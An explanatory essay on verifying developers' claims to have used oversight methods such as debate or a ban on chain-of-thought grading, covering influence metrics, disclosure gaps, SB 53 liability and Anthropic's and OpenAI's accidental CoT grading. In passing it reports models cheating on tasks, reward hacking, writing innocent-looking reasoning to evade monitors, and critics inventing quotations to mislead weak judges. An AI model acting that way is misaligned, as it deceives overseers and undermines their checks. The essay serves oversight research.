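# Checking whether an AI developer used the oversight method it claims to have used in training

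## What an oversight method is and what a claim to have used one says

An oversight method is a specified procedure for producing or restricting the feedback that shapes an AI model during training. One example is staging a debate between two models in front of a judge. Another is a rule that no grader may read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers have a reason to adopt such methods because training reinforces whatever a grader scores highly, and graders make more mistakes as the work gets longer and harder to check. A developer that has adopted a method may say so in a technical report, promise it to a customer, or have to demonstrate it to a regulator. The claim is about weeks of computation inside the company's own data centres, which almost nobody outside the company will see. How far an outsider could check it depends on how training works and exactly what the developer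 claimed.

### A training run in order

Developers build a language model in stages. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes these stages for Beam, a recent model that anyone may download and that has about 500 billion parameters (the numbers set by training).

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Reflection did this with 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific text, then trained for a shorter period on more selective data and longer documents. No one has to grade the model's answers, because the text contains the right one. Everything after this is called post-training, which is where feedback starts to matter.

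Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a good response. The model is trained on the same kind of prediction as before, now using these demonstrations. People write some of them, but models now write many. For the coding and reasoning half of its pipeline, Reflection generated demonstrations with an earlier version of its own model and kept those that passed filters for correctness and quality.

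Developers collect people's preferences to judge qualities that no program can test, such as tone or helpfulness. Reflection asked annotators to compare a response from its model with one from another system, and to rate responses on nine attributes, including clarity and focus. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection averaged the labels of the three who agreed most. It collected new labels every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts each time.

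That is far too few to score millions of responses, so developers build a reward model, which imitates the human judgments. In the textbook version, it gives each response a number r, and the developer fits those numbers so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the two numbers are equal and about 88% when A's is higher by 2. Reflection used a variant in which a language model compares the new response with a fixed reference response and returns one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which are converted to a reward between 0 and 1.

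In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. An attempt and its reward make up an episode, and the program, model or person that scores the attempt is the grader. Reflection used a common scheme in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the result by the spread of rewards within the group, and makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Beam's largest run produced over 100 million episodes in four weeks, from a pool of nearly one million tasks. Its graders were test programs for code, strict comparisons with a known answer for mathematics, and models that applied written scoring guides to material such as financial documents.

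The last stage in Beam's case was distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The student model writes a response, a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Reflection had trained two teachers, one for technical work and one for safety and helpfulness, and merged them this way. Other developers use different pipelines. The one in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) merges twelve specialist teachers into one released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek entirely replaced its previous stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from specialists. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has distillation before reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* (2025) has a stage of preference tuning between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

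The variation matters for anyone checking a claim, because the graders may not have been used to train the released model directly. They may have been used to train a teacher model, or the teacher's predecessor, whose behavior the released model then learned to copy.

### Where an oversight method enters

An oversight method applies wherever a person or an automated system judges a model's output and the judgment changes the training. The most obvious example is the grader in reinforcement learning, but a filter that removes bad demonstrations and an annotator who compares two responses also count. A method can change who judges, what help they get, or how much they see.

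In debate, two models (often two copies of one model) argue for different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments. A human or a model picks the winner, which receives the reward. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent has an incentive to expose it. If so, a judge could supervise answers that it could not have worked out alone. Whether this is true is disputed, and a developer could run debates faithfully without settling the question.

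In critique-assisted human feedback, a model writes a critique of a response, pointing out possible errors. A human annotator reads the response and the critique before rating the response. The developer trains the reward model on this rating as on any other.

An AI can also do the grading, using principles that people wrote. Beam's principles are ranked in tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant override everything else, accuracy and instruction-following come next, and helpful habits apply where no other principle does. During safety training, a judge model passed responses that refused or redirected harmful requests and responses that answered harmless ones.

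A ban on chain-of-thought grading prevents graders from seeing the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so the reward cannot depend on that text. The ban is meant to keep the reasoning informative for people who monitor it, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it while continuing to misbehave.

### What a claim commits the developer to

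"We used debate" is a positive claim, and taken literally it is very weak, because one real debate that affected one reward makes it true. An outsider who authenticates one such episode has verified the claim but learned almost nothing about the other hundred million training episodes.

"We never graded the chain of thought" is a negative claim. A single episode in which the chain of thought was graded would refute it, but finding no such episode in a sample doesn't prove it, because there may be one among the episodes nobody examined. If one episode in ten thousand broke the rule in a run the size of Beam's, that would still be about 10,000 episodes. The evidence therefore has to cover the whole run and include some reason to believe that it does, which is often harder to provide.

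A claim about the whole run also has to account for changes made during training and for the models that supplied demonstrations. Reflection changed its mixture of tasks five times during the main reinforcement learning run and kept updating its scoring guides as the model found new ways to cheat, so a grader's settings in the first week prove little about its settings in the fourth. Some demonstrations came from older checkpoints (saved earlier states of the model), one of which had itself been through reinforcement learning. Others came from an open-weight model (one that anyone may download), presumably another company's, since Beam was Reflection's first. A developer can hardly vouch for how somebody else trained a model whose responses it used. A sensible claim not to have used a method would state which of these models it covers.

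Reflection also makes a negative claim, but its wording leaves the scope unclear. In software-engineering and terminal tasks, a judge looked for cheating in attempts that had passed their tests, and it received only the final code change. Reflection adds that it monitored the chain of thought for signs of an intention to cheat but did not apply "direct optimization pressure to it". An outsider checking this claim would need to know whether it covers other tasks, because it appears in a passage about only these two kinds. In professional knowledge work, a separate judge examined the "trajectory" behind each document and gave zero reward for shortcuts. Reflection's account of that judge does not make clear whether the trajectory included the reasoning.

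The word "direct" also narrows the claim. If staff had read the monitor's findings and then removed tasks or rewritten scoring guides, the reasoning would have influenced training indirectly, which the claim allows. A length penalty favoured attempts that used fewer tokens, which plausibly shortened the reasoning regardless of its content. In fine-tuning, Reflection openly selected and edited reasoning. A judge checked that the reasoning in tool-use demonstrations fitted the action taken, and a model rewrote the reasoning in safety demonstrations so that it no longer read like a recital of company policy. None of this contradicts the claim as written, but it would be wrong to conclude from the claim that no judgment of Beam's reasoning ever affected Beam.

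Quantified claims, such as "we used debate on every task of type T" or "on 30% of them", fall between positive and negative claims. To check one, an outsider needs a definition of type T, a full count of the tasks that meet it, and a count of those on which the method ran. The full count is easy to neglect, but a developer that is allowed to decide afterwards which tasks belonged to type T can make almost any percentage true. A claim about every task also includes a negative claim, that no task of type T went without debate, but checking it only requires searching the tasks of that type. A bare positive claim, such as "we used debate", does not rule out partial use, in which the developer applies the method to only some of what the claim covers.

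Vague wording is a common problem in developers' disclosures. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury lists it among the main reasons outsiders could not directly verify most of the 61 public claims he examined.

### A true claim and a safe model

Checking whether a developer used an oversight method differs from testing the resulting model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or characterising the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Checking whether a developer used debate is therefore verification, while testing whether the resulting model helps people build weapons is evaluation. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. A developer may run every debate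 as promised, but with a judge so easily misled that the model learns to mislead it, or may skip the debates and get a well-behaved model by other means.

It is hard to infer from a model's good behaviour which method produced it. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues rate access to the finished model as the least ambiguous basis for judging how it behaves, but note that this kind of test "ignores the means used to obtain an AI system". They add that the same training procedure can produce very different models, depending on the data and the model's starting state.

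When developing Beam, for example, Reflection enlarged its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the training data and recipe fixed. On an early version of its tests, the rate at which the teacher wrongly refused harmless requests fell by 48.7%. An outsider comparing the two teachers might well have guessed that the oversight method was new, though only the size had changed. Later training stages make the method even harder to infer from behavior. Reinforcement learning raised the teacher's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%; distillation then lowered the first figure by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. The public sees the combined result. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, which is useful to know, but developers could reach a similar figure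 with different graders, or with heavier filtering of demonstrations and no special grader.

A finished model might carry subtler traces of its training than its scores on a safety test. But *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on verifying claims about models that several parties train together, states that outsiders cannot verify claims about a closed model's training if they can reach the model only through a programming interface, and that people typically accept such claims on "reputational trust". Open weights help less than one might expect. An outsider could try to repeat the training, but the hardware for a large model would be expensive, and the developer may keep the code and data confidential.

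### Error, corner-cutting and fraud

A developer can make a false claim without lying. Brundage and colleagues distinguish errors, which are unintentional, from fraud, which is intentional deception. Corner-cutting falls between the two, where people knowingly do less than the procedure requires but don't set out to fabricate anything.

A developer can make a false claim by mistake. For example, it might ban grading of the chain of thought, but when an engineer adds a new set of tasks, a default setting sends the whole transcript, including the reasoning, to the grader. Nobody notices, and the company states in good faith that it did not grade the chain of thought. A checker can find this error in the records because the grader's input contains the reasoning.

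Corner-cutting leaves less clear evidence. A debate needs several long responses from the models, while an ordinary judge needs only one, so a team that has promised to use debate on all its research tasks will be tempted to drop it whenever the schedule slips. Suppose the team does so for the final two weeks but leaves the claim in its technical report, drafted months earlier, unchanged. The existing records are probably accurate but may be sparse, and the people who know where the gap is have little reason to point it out. Commercial pressure also encourages corner-cutting. Brundage and colleagues warn that without credible audits, responsible developers bear the higher cost of safety work while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense".

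A developer committing fraud may also falsify the evidence. Staff might generate debate transcripts after training has ended, delete the episodes that break the ban, or show an inspector a compliant training run and release a model from another. A sample of records chosen by the developer could reveal the engineer's mistake but quite possibly not the missing fortnight, and it would be almost useless for detecting fraud. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect audits at their lower assurance levels (stated degrees of confidence in an audit's conclusions) to catch some errors but to be less likely to catch fraud.

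The categories describe what people know and intend, and people in the same company can differ in both. The executive who signs a statement may be honestly mistaken about a shortcut that a team three levels below her knowingly took. An interviewer might then correctly judge that she is sincere, but her sincerity would not be evidence that the claim was true.

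## Full, partial and nominal use of a method

A developer can truthfully say "we trained this model with debate" after very different training runs. Under full use, debate shapes the reward in every episode the claim covers. Under partial use, it shapes the reward in only some of them. Under nominal use, the debates take place but hardly affect the trained model, perhaps because another score nearly always outweighs the judge's verdict. An outsider who doesn't know which of these the developer meant can't determine whether the claim is true just by gathering more evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes hardware that keeps verifiable records of training, acknowledges that the records might show that a developer used reinforcement learning, but that this fact alone "may not be very useful".

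To make its claim checkable, the developer has to state how much of the training the method covered, how faithfully staff followed it, how much it changed the rewards, and what training came afterwards.

### Coverage and fidelity

Coverage is the share of the relevant episodes or stages to which the developer applied the method. It depends on what counts as one episode or stage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to debate mathematics problems against itself. The model proposed a solution in one role and criticised it in the other, and a weaker model judged. About half of each batch trained the solver and half the critic. A developer that reports 600,000 debate episodes from such a setup might mean 600,000 solutions, or 300,000 solutions and 300,000 critiques.

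Percentages can be just as unclear. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had seen the chain of thought, the safety research group Redwood Research examined the company's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer could not tell whether the published percentages referred to all of the reinforcement learning or only to the affected portion.

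Fidelity is how closely the procedure that staff ran matches the specification. Small departures can matter a great deal, even between runs that a technical report could all call "debate". When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. In other preliminary runs, they used a critic that did not learn alongside the solver, and debate did no better than an ordinary model grader.

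Anyone checking whether a developer used the oversight method it claims would need to see the rule that converts verdicts into rewards as well as the prompts. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it more whenever the solver lost, so it learned to attack correct solutions.

### Influence

Influence is how much the method changed the rewards, and through them the model. The effect on rewards can be written as a ratio:

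influence = SD(R_with − R_without) / SD(R_with)

R_with is the reward an episode received, R_without is the reward it would have received with the method switched off, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The developer can estimate the ratio by scoring a sample of episodes both ways. The ratio is zero if the method changes no rewards or raises them all by the same amount. A shared bonus should not count, because the common training scheme described earlier subtracts the average reward of each group of attempts, which cancels the bonus out. For the same reason, the developer should measure the spread among attempts at the same task.

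Redwood Research asked OpenAI for a closely related figure: the average difference between the rewards from graders that could see the chain of thought and graders that could not, divided by the standard deviation of reward. Elsewhere the review uses the standard deviation of the difference instead of the average, as the formula above does. The choice matters when an effect is rare but strong. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and seeing the reasoning makes the grader change a 1 to a 0 in one episode in a thousand. The average difference is 0.001, or 0.2% of the standard deviation of reward, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.032, or 6%. The reviewer worried about such a case, in which a grader penalises only the rare attempts whose reasoning mentions power-seeking goals, and the model learns to stop mentioning them.

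Model graders are also inconsistent, so two scores for the same episode may differ by chance. The developer should score some episodes twice with the method off and use the difference as a baseline. In OpenAI's comparison, showing a grader the reasoning changed its verdicts about as often as slightly rewording its prompt with the reasoning still hidden. The comparison ruled out a large effect from showing the reasoning, but not a small one.

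A small effect may still add up over a long run. Redwood Research estimates that if the ratio is one in ten thousand, training on N episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which the effect accounts for all the variation in reward. The reviewer expects this to hold for the simplest algorithms with small updates, but acknowledges that the teams running the largest training runs probably know much more. The estimate may not hold when the model learns to exploit one part of the reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) combined a main reward with an auxiliary one and found that changing their weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over, but not whether it did.

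### Timing

Timing covers the stage at which the developer applied the method and everything that happened to the model afterwards. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small chat models on three harmless tasks (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six orders. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 33.5% on average afterwards. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the rate more when the model had already been fine-tuned on the other two tasks, by 12.9 and 21.7 percentage points in the two orders where science came last, compared with 4.6 points when it came first.

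This damage is avoidable. When the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 and also trained the model to match its original outputs on those examples, Llama ended at 1.1%. But this also made it refuse more harmless requests, 10.4% on one test compared with 4.8% originally.

A model's safety also rises and falls during ordinary development. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at different stages of training. On one set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 35.4% in the pretrained model to 4.8% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, then rose to 9.8% by the end of reinforcement learning. The cause is unclear because the stages used different data as well as different methods, but a claim about the fine-tuning stage would still describe a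 safer model than the one users received.

A short training stage can have a large effect. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that fine-tuning on demonstrations changed the parameters much more than reinforcement learning did, and suggests that this is why fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned through reinforcement learning. An outsider who has confirmed that the developer used debate until the last episode should still ask whether any fine-tuning followed.

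### A worked example

Suppose a rule requires "debate-based feedback for all reinforcement learning on research tasks". A developer runs 1,000,000 episodes on such tasks and uses debate in 600,000. In those episodes, the debate score carries a tenth of the weight in the reward, and an ordinary grader's score carries the rest. The other 400,000 episodes, including the final 50,000 of the run, use only the ordinary grader.

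| Reading of the rule | Did the developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Debate contributed to some of the training | Yes |
| Debate contributed to most episodes | Yes, to 60% |
| Every task had a debate in at least one attempt | The totals don't settle it |
| Debate contributed to every episode | No, 400,000 had none |
| Debate was the main source of reward | No, by weight |
| Debate made a real difference to the rewards | It depends on the scores |
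| Debate continued until the end | No, it stopped 50,000 episodes early |

To find out whether debate made a real difference, call the ordinary grader's score G and the debate score D. The reward in a debated episode is 0.9G + 0.1D. Without debate it would have been G, so debate changed it by 0.1(D − G). If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, then:

influence = 0.1 × √(2(1 − ρ)) / √(0.82 + 0.18ρ)

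Debate's effect accounts for 16% of the variation in reward if the scores are unrelated and 6% if their correlation is 0.8. If the scores always agree, the share is zero, and the 600,000 debates the developer paid for changed nothing. By Redwood Research's rough rule, 600,000 episodes at 6% are equivalent to about 39,000 episodes in which debate's effect accounted for all the variation.

A score's weight alone is a poor guide to its influence, because the spread of the scores matters as well. *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains that the variance of a summed reward depends on how much each part varies and how the parts vary together. Suppose the debate score has one tenth of the weight and a standard deviation of 0.5, because judges usually give 0 or 1, while the ordinary grader's scores bunch together with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two scores are unrelated, debate's influence is about 75%.

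"All" plainly means every episode, so this developer broke the rule. But a developer that staged a debate in all 1,000,000 episodes and gave the score a thousandth of the weight would comply, even though the influence would be at most about 0.2% if the scores were equally spread. Coverage also wouldn't reveal that the missing debates were at the end of the run, because it would still be 60% if those 50,000 episodes had come at the start.

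### Cases that a simple count misses

A developer could run every debate as specified and still gain nothing because the judge is too weak. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate, in which a critic argues against a model's proposed answer, with a one-sided procedure in which the model defends its answer unopposed. The comparison used coding and logic problems and five pairs of models, each with a debater stronger than the judge. Debate made the judge more accurate in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

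The influence ratio could miss this failure because it measures how much the rewards changed, not whether they improved. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Such debates could change many rewards for the worse. Adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

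A specification can address part of the problem by naming the judge. It should at least state whether a model may stand in for a person, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the two respond differently to debate. Elasky and colleagues also suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. These tests need problems with known answers, but developers want debate mostly for tasks without them, and neither team has shown that its results carry over to such tasks.

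Human judges who approve nearly everything pose a different problem. Suppose annotators approve 97% of responses, with or without a critique to read, and the model makes eight attempts at each task. If the approvals are independent, all eight attempts pass in 78% of groups, and those groups give the model nothing to learn from. The influence ratio could still be high. If critiques changed the verdict in just 1% of episodes, half in each direction, the ratio would be 59%, because the reward hardly varies. The developer would therefore have to publish the approval rate alongside the ratio. A good model might deserve a 97% approval rate, so the annotators would also need to judge some responses with known errors.

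Approving a wrong answer is also more harmful than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues point out that a wrongful approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. Debate cut wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairs where it helped, though the judges were models rather than people.

Some companies might apply a method only to their flagship model. The claim "We train our models with debate" would then be false of the cheaper models that many customers use, even if the company used debate throughout the flagship's training. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company from one component examined in isolation. They also want audits to consider models that a company uses only internally, which a claim about "released models" would leave out. A company could remove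 the ambiguity by listing the covered models by version.

The hardest case is a model whose own training followed the rules but which learned from a model whose training didn't. Suppose a developer grades the chain of thought of model A, bans the practice for model B, and then fine-tunes B on A's outputs. The developer can truthfully say that nobody graded B's reasoning, but if A learned to leave awkward things out of its reasoning, B may learn to do the same. Redwood Research raises this possibility for OpenAI's models, some of which learn from the outputs of earlier models.

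Removing A's reasoning from the data might not be enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune the student on those numbers and ask it about animals. The student may share the teacher's preference for cats, even though the numbers had nothing to do with cats. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that filtering the data by its meaning may not control which traits the student inherits.

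The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as successive models from one company sometimes do. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student mainly learns an internal direction that matches the teacher's bias, but it is still unknown why some traits transfer and others don't. Evidence that a fondness for cats can transfer doesn't show that a habit of guarded reasoning can, but the possibility is one more reason for developers to state which models a claim covers.

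### How precise a specification should be

Precise specifications are useful because people can check them. Reasonable people could argue indefinitely about whether the developer in the worked example "used debate", but they could soon agree on whether the debate score carried at least half the weight in every episode on a list of tasks fixed before training. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against.

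*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that a developer can comply with California's advanced AI law, SB 53, even when nobody can verify some of the most important safety claims involved, such as the absence of hidden objectives. It presents Singapore's AI Verify scheme as preferable because that scheme limits its claims to what tests can support, such as robustness to specified inputs.

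The argument against precise rules is that they encourage companies to comply only literally. A company could fully obey a ban on chain-of-thought grading and still end up with a model whose reasoning is uninformative. The model might inherit the problem from an earlier one, or rewards for the final answer might also change the reasoning. The Redwood Research reviewer mentions both possibilities and thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on the ban. Brundage and colleagues likewise worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

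Supporters of precise rules can reply that vague rules are even easier to satisfy literally, since a single debate would be enough. That seems right, and a rule could also set a minimum for the judge's influence. But critics can answer that a developer could game the minimum too. With the weights in the worked example and equally spread scores, a judge who tossed a coin would have an influence of 16%, while a careful judge who mostly agreed with the ordinary grader would have 6%. A 10% minimum would therefore accept the judge who tossed a coin and reject the careful one.

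Precise rules also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, which would have been a fair reason for a rule not to require them. But they had not tested debate in training. Kenton and colleagues did so in August and found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. They also hope to replace their 150-word limit, because it prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors.

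The usual reply is to date the specification and revise it. A law could state the purpose, and each developer could write down the exact procedure before a training run begins. This is probably the most workable arrangement, but it lets the developer choose an easy procedure, so somebody else has to judge whether the procedure serves the purpose. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria. Those auditors would need to work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), in a discussion of possible agreements to limit the pace of AI development, notes that checking highly specific technical commitments depends on access to internal systems, records and the staff who carry out the commitments.

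## What developers state, and cases in which the statement was wrong

Outsiders without that kind of access have to start with what the developer publishes. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies in a race may be tempted to overstate their commitment to responsible development. Limited access makes overstatement easier, and companies commonly defend the limits by citing trade secrets, privacy or security.

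### Public claims

Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and used his own six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim from the information released with it. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test procedures, and readers' lack of access to the context in which the tests took place.

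Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the figure is rough. Even if the claims had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%, and a different rubric might give a different result. The audit also measured whether readers could check the claims, not whether the claims were true. The figure may still be too optimistic for claims about oversight methods, because readers can often reproduce a benchmark score by running the benchmark on the released model, but they can't rerun the training to see what the graders received.

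Safety claims seem to be especially hard to check. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (documents that accompany a released model) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, compared with 26.3% of the safety claims. Another 28.1% of the safety claims had no support.

A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52% overall but 17% on the commitment to secure model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security but not disclosed it.

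Descriptions of training are often too general to be wrong. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI explains that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer. This description doesn't specify what the graders saw. OpenAI later disclosed that they saw the chain of thought in part of that model's training.

### Answers given to an auditor

An auditor or regulator can ask a company for a formal, signed statement of fact. The company doesn't choose the questions, so it can't avoid an awkward subject by leaving it out. The statement has a date and fixed wording, and the person who signs it has a personal reason to make sure it is right, but may still be mistaken.

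METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 when it tested the model in 2025. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion would be much weaker if OpenAI had trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

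The public can't judge whether the answers deserved that confidence. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato explained that the published evaluation omitted details and specific language from the checklist, but said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. Without the exact wording, other people can't tell how strong an assurance each answer gives.

METR has continued to ask companies for information of this kind. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced plans for regular industry-wide assessments that would draw partly on information requested from developers. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from an earlier questionnaire and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR understood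 informally that these teams were checking for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions because of their review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In the same evaluation, METR credited OpenAI with refraining from training against the chain of thought. METR was reassured partly by how visible the model's faults were. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. METR reasoned that a company able to detect and report such behaviour would probably notice worse. A better-behaved successor would be harder to interpret, since it might have stopped misbehaving or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling these apart requires deep access to internal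 systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

### Liability for false statements

A false statement may also be illegal. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not make such statements about how they implement it or whether they comply with it.

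The law doesn't mention debate or chain-of-thought grading. It would probably cover a false claim to have used a method if the developer's framework listed that method as a safeguard against catastrophic risk, but probably not a false claim in a blog post that debate makes a model better at mathematics. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

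SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis lists both this exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the bill's amendments. The penalty applies to each violation and only to the larger developers, and only the Attorney General can sue. For the smallest company above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

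The exemption probably protects a company whose engineer made a mistake that nobody could reasonably be expected to notice, but it wouldn't protect one that fabricated debate transcripts. Corner-cutting is harder to classify, because an executive may sincerely believe a claim that her staff know to be false. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable for her not to ask. The law may help settle such disputes, because a developer that removes trade secrets from a required document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

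Companies can also face legal trouble when their public statements differ from what they tell regulators. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a case involving Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the vehicle had stopped on impact, but federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court allowed key claims to proceed after comparing the two accounts. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that Cruise had committed fraud.

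The court also held that investors couldn't sue over the description of the cars as "fully driverless", which they would have understood to mean only that no safety driver was on board, but could sue over "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines the term. "Debate" and "critique-assisted feedback" have no comparable definition, so a developer accused of misusing either term could argue that it had used the term in a different sense.

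New York's RAISE Act will create more records to compare. From January 2027, it will require developers to give the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and prohibit material falsehoods in them.

However, liability may make developers less willing to say anything precise. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest checking investor statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". They also suggest using plain, nontechnical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. This is reasonable legal advice, but following it would turn "we used debate on every research task" into something like "debate informs our approach to oversight", which nobody can check. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies will find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all.

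SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to summarise their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their frameworks. But they don't have to describe the feedback used in training unless the framework makes it relevant. If a law punishes false claims about oversight methods without requiring specific claims, developers may respond mainly by making vaguer ones.

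### Chain-of-thought grading at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a developer breaking its own rule on chain-of-thought grading. The rule protects a model's reasoning, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says may reveal things the model is rewarded for leaving out of its answers.

Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, clarifying that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model’s chain of thought". This may well be true, since Opus 4.5 is not among the models that Anthropic later listed as affected by an error. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, had been exposed to the signal used to supervise it. Redwood Research attributes this to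 Anthropic's unclear priorities about avoiding such exposure, and credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying the matter. The company had not clearly decided what its rule was, and an auditor looking for a software fault would have missed that problem.

The system card for the next model in the series, Opus 4.6, disclosed a technical error that had exposed the chain of thought in a small number of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood Research puts the share at less than 0.01%, but notes that the error could still have affected the model's behaviour because the end of training may be particularly influential.

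Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in April 2026, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers. Anthropic wrote that it does not train against the chain of thought "with two exceptions". First, it had selected some of the fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models' transcripts, using filters that had access to the chain of thought. Second, a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in a number of reinforcement learning environments (the software that sets a task and scores the attempt). In some cases that code included preference models (also called reward models).

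The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research later applied the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview.

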